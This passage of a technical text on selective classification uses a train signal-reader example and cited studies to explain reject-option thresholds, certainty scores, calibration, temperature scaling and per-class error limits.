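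When the system followed the most probable diagnosis, it chose the wrong treatment for 21.8% of 307 malignant or precancerous lesions. Using the median of the experts' thresholds reduced this to 5.2%. Thresholds did less well in a harder test on patients with many moles, where doctors could also monitor a mole instead of removing it. They led to the removal of 14 of 55 early melanomas, while a model trained on the experts' table of rewards and penalties led to the removal of 34 and the monitoring of another 11. That model used information from all of a patient's moles together, so the reward table may not be the only reason for the better result. Barata and colleagues acknowledge that they asked doctors and not patients, who might have weighed the harms differently.

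Engineers who still don't want to state a cost can set a limit instead. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compared three ways of saying what a classifier with a reject option should achieve:

- In the cost-based formulation, engineers set a cost for each rejection and minimise the expected total cost.
- In the bounded-risk formulation, they set the highest selective risk they will tolerate and maximise coverage.
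- In the bounded-coverage formulation, they set the lowest coverage they will tolerate and minimise selective risk.

Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same form of rule. The classifier predicts the class with the lowest expected cost, and that cost, $\rho(x)$, decides whether to accept the prediction:

$$\text{accept if } \rho(x) < \gamma, \qquad \text{reject if } \rho(x) > \gamma$$

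If $\rho(x)$ equals $\gamma$, the system accepts with a fixed probability, which lets it meet the limit exactly. The formulations differ only in how they set $\gamma$. In the cost-based formulation, $\gamma$ is the cost of a rejection.

Under a limit on risk, the best rule accepts predictions from least to most risky and stops before exceeding the limit. If a rule rejected a safer prediction while accepting a riskier one, swapping the two would reduce errors without changing coverage. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) derives the same order from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, by comparing how common an input is among correct predictions with how common it is among incorrect ones.

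An invented set of 1,000 images shows where each formulation stops. All errors count the same here, and each row assumes that the system also accepts the rows above it:

| Images in group | Chance of error for each | Expected errors in group | Coverage so far | Selective risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.1% | 0.8 | 80% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 90% | 0.31% |
| 60 | 10% | 6 | 96% | 0.92% |
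| 40 | 40% | 16 | 100% | 2.48% |

If a rejection counts as 0.05 of an error, the system accepts the first two groups. A minimum coverage of 90% gives the same result. With a maximum selective risk of 1%, the system accepts the first three groups and can also accept two images from the last group, each with a 40% chance of error. The 1% limit applies to the average over all accepted images, so the 800 easy images leave room for a few very risky ones.

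A limit on risk also implies a cost of rejection, even if nobody has written it down. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, by Franc and Prusa, gives the explicit relation between the two. In the example, the 1% limit implies that a rejection is 0.4 times as bad as an error, which makes an error 2.5 times as bad as a rejection. If the errors were missed stops and the rejections needless ones, engineers who regard a missed stop as 1,000 times as bad as a needless one would have chosen a limit that understates this ratio by a factor of 400. It therefore makes sense to work out the implied cost of any proposed limit and ask whether anyone would defend it.

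When the fallback is an ordinary class, the benefit of accepting a prediction varies from image to image. Accepting proceed saves a needless stop only if the signal doesn't show stop. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) covers this situation by maximising a total reward while limiting the total loss. The best rule accepts the inputs with the lowest ratio of expected loss to expected reward. For a proceed prediction, the ratio is

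$$\frac{1000\, p_{\text{stop}} + 10\, p_{\text{caution}}}{1 - p_{\text{stop}}}$$

Accepting whenever this quantity is at most 1 gives the rule from the cost table. With a limit on total loss, the cutoff can differ from 1, but the order of the images stays the same.

A classifier can meet an overall limit on errors and still have a high error rate in a rare class, so engineers may want a limit for each class. Hjort worked out the best rule for this in 1986, in a chapter written with Jon Helgeland, but noted that its constants are difficult to find in practice. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, point out that two such limits may be impossible to meet together unless the classifier can abstain. Abstaining helps because it counts as an error for neither class. Falling back to stop makes a limit on missed stops easier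 to meet but a limit on needless stops harder to meet.

### Switching only where it reduces risk most

Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, start from a system that already exists and ask how to make it safe with as few changes as possible. Engineers choose a cost above which an outcome counts as a violation, and the largest share of violations they will accept, $\varepsilon$. They don't need to put a cost on a change. Theorem 3.1 of the paper describes the best policy if the true probabilities are known:

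1. For each input $x$, find $g_0(x)$, the probability that the existing system's output leads to a violation.
2. Find the output with the lowest probability of a violation, $g_*(x)$. This output is the fallback for that input.
3. Subtract to get $\Delta(x) = g_0(x) - g_*(x)$, the reduction in risk from switching to the fallback.
4. Switch the inputs with the largest $\Delta(x)$, and stop when the overall share of violations has fallen to $\varepsilon$.

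If the existing system is within the limit, it stays unchanged. If even the fallbacks would exceed the limit, no policy can meet it.

Suppose the existing signal reader always outputs the top class, and a violation is any outcome that costs 100 or more. The only violations are then reading a stop signal as caution or proceed, so outputting stop never causes one. For any image read as caution or proceed, $\Delta(x)$ is the probability that the signal shows stop. Of the two images with a probability of 0.99 for proceed, the one with 0.01 on stop is among the first to switch, and the one with 0.01 on caution doesn't need to switch. If the engineers lower the cutoff to 10, reading caution as proceed also becomes a violation. For proceed predictions, $\Delta(x)$ is then one minus the top probability, which is the same for both images. The theorem counts violations regardless of size, so it treats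 a cost of 10 the same as a cost of 1,000.

Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays with four diagnoses and four possible actions, using estimated probabilities and a threshold chosen on calibration data. Their cost table has the same structure as the signal reader's:

| Action | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
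| Quarantine | 8 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Additional testing | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If a violation means a cost of 7 or more, additional testing is a safe fallback because it never costs more than 6. The existing system was already cautious and had a violation rate of 4%. To reduce this to 2%, the new policy switched 6% of patients to additional testing, and the average cost rose from 0.53 to 0.63. Sending everyone for additional testing would have cost 3.42 on average.

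With a cutoff of 4, testing a healthy patient is itself a violation, so no action is completely safe, and the fallback has to be the action with the lowest estimated risk for each patient. When a different version of the existing system had a violation rate of 18%, the policy met a 10% limit on violations by switching 9% of patients. Joshi and colleagues had to switch 22% to meet the same limit when they chose patients at random.

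## Measuring how certain the network is

The examples so far have mostly used the top softmax value as the certainty score. Engineers can compute other scores from the same outputs, and these can rank the same images differently, so the choice of score affects which predictions the system accepts.

### Five scores for the same image

For the green light with low sun behind it, the signal reader computed probabilities of 0.08 for stop, 0.31 for caution and 0.61 for proceed. For the green light on a clear evening, they were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97. The table compares five scores for these two images, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities and $k$ is the most probable class.

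| Score | Formula | Low sun | Clear evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax value | $p_{(1)}$ | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Agreement among $M$ networks | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathbb{1}[h_m(x) = k]$ | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Distance from the class average $c_k$ | $\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - c_{k,i})^2}$ | 0.45 | 0.01 |

High entropy or a large distance means low certainty, so the system accepts a prediction if the value is below the threshold.

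The top softmax value is still the standard baseline for predicting when an image classifier will fail, according to *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026). *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) notes that this value can work well even for networks trained with a separate output for rejecting inputs.

The margin is small when the top two classes have similar probabilities. Engineers can also compute it from the raw scores before softmax, which gives $\ln(p_{(1)}/p_{(2)})$, or 0.68 for the image in low sun. The choice of units can matter a lot. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) describes LIRICAL, a program that ranks possible rare diseases and expresses each result as both a likelihood ratio and a probability. The diseases rank in the same order in both units, but the margin's advantage over the plain score was +0.056 in one and −0.281 in the other.

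Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes share it equally, which gives 1.10 for three classes. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) uses entropy to decide which medical classifications to withhold.

Agreement requires an ensemble of networks trained separately for the same task. Suppose five networks classify the image taken in low sun, and their probabilities for proceed are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.25. The average is 0.61, but the last two networks give caution a higher probability, so the agreement is 0.6. If all five had computed 0.61, the agreement would be 1. Agreement among five networks can take only a few values, which leaves few possible thresholds. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) describes the same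 problem with language models that state their own certainty. Many systems therefore average the networks' probabilities for each class and use the highest average as the measure of certainty.

Sikar, Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, proposed the distance score. They average the softmax outputs of all correct predictions of a class, then measure how far a new output is from that average. With an invented average of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.96 for proceed, the distance for the image in low sun is

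$$\sqrt{(0.08-0.01)^2 + (0.31-0.03)^2 + (0.61-0.96)^2} \approx 0.45$$

Sikar and colleagues tested the distance score on a small network's predictions for 60,000 handwritten digits. Accepting only outputs within 0.30 of the class average kept 97.2% of the digits and raised accuracy from 98.46% to 99.42%. A limit of 0.05 kept 91.8% and raised accuracy to 99.84%. The stricter limit rejected 839 wrong predictions and 4,105 correct ones, and let 87 errors through. The network had trained on these digits, so the figures are probably optimistic. They also didn't compare the score with a plain threshold on the top softmax value, so it is unclear whether calculating the distance helps.

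*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives an example in which two certainty scores rank a pair of images differently. One image has probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the other has 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The first has the higher top value, but the second has the larger margin. In tests of two networks on two image datasets, the top softmax value, entropy and margin each came first at least once.

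If the three classes are proceed, caution and stop, the margin is larger for the image with a 22% chance of a stop signal. Outputting proceed has an expected cost of about 222 for that image and 14 for the other, using the earlier cost table. None of the five scores accounts for the costs of different errors.

### Calibration and ranking

A certainty score is calibrated if its values match how often predictions are right, so that nine in ten predictions with a score of 0.9 are correct. It ranks well if wrong predictions get lower scores than correct ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write perfect calibration as

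$$P(Y = \hat{y}(X) \mid s(X) = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $s$ its score. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into groups with similar scores, find the difference between accuracy and average score in each group, and average these differences by group size. Suppose 600 predictions have an average score of 0.99 and 96% are right, while another 400 have an average of 0.80 and 76% are right. The ECE is then $0.6 \times 0.03 + 0.4 \times 0.04 = 0.034$.

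A common measure of ranking is the AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. An accurate classifier can have a low AURC even if its certainty score ranks its predictions badly. Researchers therefore calculate the excess AURC by subtracting the AURC that the same predictions would have if ranked perfectly. The excess AURC is zero if every error has a lower certainty score than every correct prediction.

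A certainty score can be well calibrated without separating errors from correct answers, and the reverse is also possible. If a network is right on 90% of images and gives every prediction a score of 0.9, its scores are perfectly calibrated but can't be used to tell which predictions are wrong. If it gives 0.999 to every correct prediction and 0.99 to every wrong one, the scores rank the predictions perfectly, but 0.99 is far too high for predictions that are all wrong.

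*Knowing When to Answer* (2026) distinguishes calibration on average from calibration for each input. Only calibration for each input guarantees that ranking predictions by their top softmax value puts them in the best order. Good average calibration can also hide differences between classes. For instance, a signal reader could be overconfident about "proceed" and underconfident about "stop".

### Temperature scaling

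Modern neural networks are often overconfident, and the most common correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the raw scores by a single number, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For the green light on a clear evening, the raw scores were 0.5, 1.0 and 5.0. A temperature of $T = 2$ halves them, which lowers the probability of proceed from 0.97 to 0.81 but leaves the top class the same. Engineers choose the $T$ that minimises the average of $-\ln p$ over a calibration set, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class.

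Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by top softmax value when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, their top softmax values are 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps have little effect in practice, although they credit *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) with finding that temperature scaling can improve selection somewhat.

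*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models that moderate online content and found that temperature scaling improved calibration but did not change the risk-coverage curve. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) applied temperature scaling to networks that label each pixel of an image. In one network that was already well calibrated, it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.035 to 0.043, while the ranking measure stayed at 0.722.

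The results differ when the system uses the rescaled probabilities to compute another score. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) rescaled the probabilities of individual tokens (the pieces of text a language model produces one at a time), then used those probabilities to judge the meaning of whole answers. Accuracy rose faster as the system rejected low-certainty answers, although two of the methods started from a lower accuracy on one dataset.

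### Which thresholds need calibrated scores

A threshold derived from costs requires calibrated probabilities. On the line with only stop and proceed signals, the raw score for proceed had to exceed the score for stop by 6.9. If the network is overconfident and dividing its scores by a temperature of 2 corrects this, the required gap doubles to 13.8. Without the correction, the classifier would accept an image with a gap of 6.9, even though the true probability of stop is about 3%, thirty times the 0.1% limit.

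A low ECE isn't enough to make such a threshold safe. The reader has to brake once the chance of a stop signal reaches 0.001, and an ECE of 0.008, which would be excellent in most tests, is eight times that. The full cost table also uses the probability of every class, so calibrating only the highest one isn't enough.

When engineers choose a threshold on labelled data, the scores only need to rank the images well. Engineers sort the calibration set by score and move the threshold until the error rate is acceptable. Rescaling the scores without changing their order changes the threshold's value but not which images the system accepts. Engineers set thresholds the same way for entropy and distance, which are not probabilities of being right.

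### An early comparison for safety-critical use

In 2020, researchers at the Fraunhofer institute IKS in Munich compared certainty scores with safety in mind. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, tested five methods:

- The top softmax value.
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs.
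- Deep ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks.
- Learned confidence, which trains the network to output a separate certainty value.
- Evidential deep learning, which trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class.

Learned confidence gives the network hints during training. It replaces the network's probabilities $p$ with $p' = cp + (1-c)y$, where $y$ is the right answer and $c$ is the network's certainty value. Lowering $c$ brings the output closer to the right answer but adds a penalty proportional to $-\ln c$, so the network does best if it lowers $c$ only for images it would probably get wrong.

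Henne and colleagues measured the remaining error rate, the share of all images with a certain but wrong prediction, and the remaining accuracy rate, the share with a certain and correct one. In the invented test of 1,000 signals, these rates are 1.5% and 88.5%. Both rates are out of all images, including those with uncertain predictions, so the remaining error rate equals selective risk multiplied by coverage.

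Deep ensembles did best on all three datasets. On handwritten digits, they reduced the remaining error rate from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with only a small loss of remaining accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best methods could reduce the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2%, but only at a remaining accuracy of 75%, which leaves 23% of the images unresolved. On German traffic signs, the top softmax value did surprisingly well, but the other methods could reach lower error rates. Henne and colleagues left out evidential deep learning there because it performed poorly.

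The top softmax value was worse at removing errors and less well calibrated with a large network than with a small one. The comparison between methods was uneven because Henne and colleagues used the large network for learned confidence and mostly the small one for the other methods.

Later studies covered more networks and scores. Galil and colleagues examined 523 classifiers, and *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) compared 13 scores on six datasets. Rabanser and Papernot cite a large 2023 study that found the top softmax value hard to beat. Rabanser and Papernot's own tests supported using ensembles but didn't show that larger networks make the top softmax value less useful.

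### The gap to an ideal selective classifier

Rabanser and Papernot compare each classifier with an ideal one that makes the same predictions but accepts every correct one before any wrong one. If $a$ is its accuracy on all inputs, the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is

$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

The gap is the difference between the accuracy a perfect ranking would achieve among accepted predictions and the accuracy the network actually achieves when it accepts the same number. In the test of 1,000 signals, the top class was right 955 times, so a perfect ranking could have accepted 900 predictions without an error. The signal reader made 15 errors in the 900 it accepted, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. The average gap over all levels of coverage equals the excess AURC.

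Rabanser and Papernot list five sources of the gap:

1. Bayes noise is the uncertainty in ambiguous images, which no classifier could remove.
2. Approximation error is the extra error of a network that falls short of the best possible rule.
3. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It is the average chance of being right among the inputs that an ideal ranking would accept, minus the same average among those actually accepted.
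4. Statistical noise comes from measuring on a limited number of examples, $n$. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
5. The last source combines imperfect training with distribution shift, meaning that conditions in use differ from those in training.

The paper's theorem states that the gap is at most the sum of these terms, but the printed formula for approximation error makes it false. The paper defines approximation error as the average of $|\eta_h - \eta|$, where $\eta$ is the probability that an image shows "proceed" and $\eta_h$ is the probability that the prediction is right. If a two-class classifier outputs "proceed" for every image and $\eta$ is always 0.3, the approximation and ranking errors are zero and the noise is 0.3, but the gap at low coverage is 0.7.

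The paper describes approximation error in words as the extra error compared with the best possible rule. This definition gives an approximation error of 0.4 and corrects the example, but the first two terms then already add up to the whole selective risk. The list is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to divide the gap into shares.

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. On artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents, more noise and simpler models both widened the gap. The gap was also wider for photographs on which human labellers disagreed. To study calibration, Rabanser and Papernot used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives the results, in which lower is better:

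| Network | Measure | Top softmax | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Excess AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| Small network | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Excess AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Excess AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
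| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged. The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter. Self-adaptive training, which changes the labels of uncertain examples during training, helped a little. Replacing the small network with a larger one helped most, partly because a network with fewer errors tends to have a lower excess AURC.

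Some forms of recalibration can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all scores in an interval with one value, so the system can no longer rank those predictions against each other. Vector scaling adjusts the raw scores of each class separately. Rabanser's thesis suggested vector scaling and a form of binning to improve the ranking, but the later paper advises against both, citing evidence that they make selection worse.

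To detect ranking error, Rabanser and Papernot also trained a second, small network to predict the mistakes a classifier makes from its internal values. If this network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own certainty score does, the score is missing useful information. On CIFAR-100, the second network did much better than the top softmax value, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly better than the ensemble. Engineers could run the same check on a signal reader before spending money on an ensemble.

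A smaller experiment with language models gave similar results. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the excess AURC was 0.107 for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for one with 12 billion. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Temperature scaling again improved calibration without reducing the gap.

The gap also grew when Rabanser and Papernot added blur, fog and other corruptions to photographs, or tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital. Neither a higher threshold nor temperature scaling addresses the cause. The analysis counts all errors equally, as Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge, so the rate of critical errors can be high even when the gap is small.

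### Scores based on likelihood ratios

If the top softmax value ranks badly, engineers can build a score from examples of the network's successes and mistakes. The ideal order in *Know When to Abstain* depends on how common an input is among correct predictions, $p_c$, and among wrong ones, $p_w$:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

Neither value is known, so any real score is an approximation. The top softmax value gives the same order as the ideal score if it is calibrated for each input. The margin between raw scores does too, provided that almost all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up. *One Score, Two Decisions* notes that the analysis includes no test of whether a given network meets this condition. The raw-score margin has the practical advantage that temperature scaling never changes the order of the margins, because it divides them all by the same number.

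The paper proposes two new scores, Δ-KNN and Δ-MDS. Both use a network's features, the internal values it computes for an image before the final scores. In its simplest form, Δ-KNN is

$$s(x) = \ln v_k(x) - \ln u_k(x)$$

where $u_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example that the network classified correctly, and $v_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest one that it got wrong. If these distances are 2 and 6, the score is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. In practice, the method averages the logarithms over the nearest $k$ examples, usually 25 to 50. Δ-MDS instead compares distances from the class averages of correct and wrong examples, allowing for how widely the examples are spread. Either score can be added to the raw-score margin with a suitable weight.

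The main tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels. For changed conditions, the researchers mixed the ordinary photographs with sketches, corrupted photographs or other variants. The table gives the AURC as a percentage, so lower is better:

| Test images | Top softmax | Raw-score margin | Δ-KNN with raw-score margin |
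|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.08 | 4.83 | 3.98 |
| ImageNet and sketches | 12.3 | 6.84 | 6.13 |
| ImageNet and corrupted photographs | 15.1 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Average of all seven image tests | 8.43 | 5.67 | 5.01 |

On average, about four fifths of the improvement came from switching to the raw-score margin, which needs no extra data. Results were similar for EVA, an image classifier trained on the same 1,000 classes, where the average over four tests fell from 5.43 with top softmax to 4.11 with the raw-score margin, and to 3.86 when combined with Δ-MDS. On Amazon product reviews under changed conditions, the raw-score margin did slightly worse than top softmax (14.1 against 13.9), and even the best combination only reached 13.6. Engineers can therefore make a better choice by comparing the scores on their own data.

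Changed conditions raised the AURC of every score in the table, mainly because the classifier made more mistakes. The paper also gives a normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. For Δ-KNN with the raw-score margin, it was 0.187 on ordinary ImageNet and 0.175 on the mixture with corrupted photographs, so the ranking was no worse. This seems more encouraging than the wider gap that Rabanser and Papernot found, but excess AURC tends to rise with the number of errors. A mixture may also be easier to rank because the corrupted images stand out, which they would not for a signal reader in fog all day.

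Δ-KNN needs little labelled data. With 0.1% of the ImageNet examples, or roughly one image per class, its combined score had an AURC of 4.81, almost the same as the raw-score margin alone. With 1%, its AURC fell to 4.58. Δ-MDS was much less reliable with so few examples, and its combined score had an AURC of 10.5 at 1%. Both methods also need examples of mistakes, which may be scarce for a network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly.

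## Setting a separate threshold for each class

A single threshold for all classes works badly, whichever certainty score the signal reader uses. False acceptances do more harm in some classes than in others, and some classes are harder to recognise or much rarer.

The cost table already implies different thresholds. If all the remaining probability belongs to stop, the reader should accept proceed only at 0.9990 or more. Outputting caution at a stop signal costs 200 instead of 1,000, so the same comparison gives

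$$200(1-p) \le p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \ge \frac{200}{201} \approx 0.9950$$

A shared threshold of 0.9990 would stop the train needlessly at many caution signals, while lowering it to 0.9950 would allow proceed predictions with five times the tolerable chance that the signal actually means stop.

Scores also mean different things for easy and difficult classes. In *A new method to control error rates in automated species identification*, Villon, Mouillot and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise 20 species of reef fish. For one wrasse, 95% of the correct identifications scored above 0.9992, and none of the errors did. For one species of bream, 95% of the correct identifications scored above 0.9878, but so did 34% of the errors.

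A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a rare class. *SCRIB* (Lin, Glass and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that sort 30-second recordings of brain activity into waking and four stages of sleep. In one dataset, only 5.3% of the recordings were of the light sleep stage N1, so a network could misclassify all of them and still be right almost 95% of the time. A single threshold kept the overall error rate below 5%, but the error rate for N1 was still extremely high.

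The fallback class usually needs no threshold. If a train's fallback class is stop, the train brakes for every stop prediction whatever its score, so a threshold could only change whether the classifier flags the image as unresolved. Without a threshold, every stop prediction counts as an accepted decision. Engineers still need one if accepted and unresolved stops have different consequences, for example if the control room may override only unresolved stops. Most published methods return "unsure" instead of an ordinary class, so they set a threshold for every class.

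### Finding each threshold

The basic procedure uses a calibration set and a target error rate for each class other than the fallback:

1. Run the network on the calibration set and group the images by predicted class.
2. Sort each group by certainty score, from highest to lowest.
3. Try each score in the group as the threshold, and count how many predictions it would accept and how many of those are wrong.
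4. Keep the lowest threshold at which the error rate is within the target.
5. If no threshold meets the target, use the fallback for every prediction of that class.

Suppose the calibration set has 560 images that the reader classifies as proceed with a score of at least 0.90, and the target is 1%. With invented counts, four of the candidate thresholds look like this:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate |
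|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | 440 | 5 | 1.14% |
| 0.95 | 520 | 5 | 0.96% |
| 0.90 | 560 | 9 | 1.61% |

Of these thresholds, 0.95 is the right choice because it is the lowest that meets the error limit. An engineer who lowered the threshold and stopped as soon as the error rate exceeded the limit would have chosen 0.99 and accepted 120 fewer predictions. The error rate can fall again as the threshold drops further, because additional correct predictions dilute the earlier errors. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses this situation and uses the same selection rule.

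Five errors in 520 is very close to the target, and the next 520 images might easily contain six. *LEC* (2025) runs a similar search over all predictions together, but requires the number of errors plus one to be less than the target rate multiplied by the number accepted. At 0.95, five errors plus one is six, which is more than 5.2, so the threshold would be 0.99. *ShiftGuard* (2026) applies the limit to an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate.

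### Thresholds without a target

Some engineers have no target error rate in mind. Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, look at the rejected predictions instead. They argue that a system should not reject significantly more correct predictions than wrong ones. For each predicted class, they try the scores of the wrong predictions as thresholds and compare the number of correct predictions among the rejected ones with the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If a threshold rejects $n$ predictions and $k$ of them are correct, it is allowed only if

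$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.5^n \le 1 - \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, up to 57 of 100 rejected predictions may be correct, or up to 7 if only 10 are rejected. The allowed share is higher for small groups because chance affects them more. The method picks the allowed threshold with the highest accuracy on accepted predictions.

On ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 88.4% to 97.4%, but coverage was only 79.7%. The benefit of separate thresholds is clearer at equal coverage. On CIFAR-100, a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every class gave 91.8% accuracy at 93.4% coverage, while separate thresholds with a looser $\delta$ gave 92.3% accuracy at the same coverage. On photographs of aircraft, the gain was 0.7 percentage points at nearly the same coverage. These gains are modest, and Kashani Motlagh and colleagues apparently chose and tested the thresholds on the same images. For another dataset,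 CINIC-10, they chose thresholds on 90,000 images and tested them on a separate 90,000. Accuracy was 93.4% on the first set and 93.2% on the second.

The coin-toss test suits the signal reader poorly because it treats a needless rejection as about as bad as an error. In the invented test of 1,000 signals, rejecting the 100 unresolved cases prevented 14 critical errors. As a group, those cases would still fail the coin-toss test by a wide margin, because the top class was right in 70 of them.

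### Counting perturbed copies

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate threshold for each class, using a different certainty score. The method makes 1,000 slightly and randomly altered copies of an image and counts how many keep the original label. If the count is above the threshold for the predicted class, the system accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it flags the image for a person to check. For example, if a green light kept its label in 940 copies and the threshold for "proceed" were 950, the signal reader would output "stop".

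The method was designed to detect adversarial inputs, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Such an image tends to lose its wrong label when random changes disturb it again. How quickly this happens depends on the class, so Katz and colleagues choose both the bar and the size of the random changes separately for each one. They try every combination on normal and adversarial images and keep the one with the highest value of

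$$0.3\, r_g + 0.7\, r_a$$

where $r_g$ is the share of normal images that pass and $r_a$ is the share of adversarial images that the system flags. The larger weight reflects the greater danger of accepting an adversarial image.

Katz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10. For one of their two networks, a ResNet, the results for four of the ten classes were:

| Predicted class | Normal images accepted | Adversarial images flagged |
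|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 99% |
| Ship | 88% | 96% |
| Airplane | 63% | 92% |
| Cat | 51% | 91% |

An earlier detector accepted 74% to 84% of the normal images in each class but flagged only 43% to 57% of the adversarial ones. But the new method flagged about half of the normal cat images, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the overall results don't meet aerospace standards. They also removed every image that the network misclassified without an attack, so the test doesn't measure how well the count detects ordinary errors. The method would accept a red light at any threshold if the network classified all 1,000 copies as "proceed".

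A second version of the method sets two thresholds per class. It accepts images that score above the upper threshold, treats those below the lower one as adversarial, and labels those in between "unknown", so people need to check only the unknown ones. The signal reader would output stop for images in either of the last two groups, so the second threshold would affect only the flag.

### Errors per output and per true class

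A threshold found by grouping images by predicted class limits the error rate per output, which is the share of accepted proceed outputs that are wrong. Engineers can also count errors per true class, such as the share of stop signals that the reader accepts as proceed:

$$P(Y \ne \text{proceed} \mid \text{accepted as proceed}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{accepted as proceed} \mid Y = \text{stop})$$

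The share of proceed outputs that are wrong can be very different from the share of stop signals accepted as proceed. Suppose a test includes 500 stop signals, and the classifier accepts five of them as proceed. If those are the only errors among the 8,500 images it accepts as proceed, they make up 0.06% of the proceed outputs but 1% of the stop signals.

The error rate per output also depends on how common each class is. If the same reader is used on a line with ten times as many stop signals and the same number of proceed signals, it will accept about 50 stop signals as proceed, and the error rate per output will rise to about 0.6%. On a line with proportionally fewer stop signals, the rate will fall. The reader itself has not changed, so the error rate per true class stays at 1% on all these lines, provided that the stop signals look the same.

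A safety requirement should therefore use the rate per true class, for example "the reader accepts at most 0.1% of stop signals as caution or proceed". Multiplying this rate by the number of stop signals that trains approach in a year gives the expected number of critical errors that year. The rate's denominator should include unresolved stop signals, because the reader handles them correctly. The rate per output is still useful for judging how far to trust a proceed output on a particular line.

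Engineers can meet an error limit for each true class by counting errors in the calibration set. Suppose the set has 500 stop signals and the limit is 1%, so at most five may be accepted as proceed or caution. The engineers might allow three as proceed and two as caution. They then set the proceed threshold just above the fourth-highest score among the stop signals that the network classified as proceed, and the caution threshold just above the third-highest score among those it classified as caution. A limit on caution signals accepted as proceed gives another proceed threshold, and the engineers use the higher of the two.

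### Correct, wrong and unsure

Villon and colleagues counted errors per true class for their fish. They chose thresholds on 6,320 images from 20 videos and tested them on 13,232 images from another 25 videos, all separate from the training videos. For images whose true species is $i$, they defined three rates:

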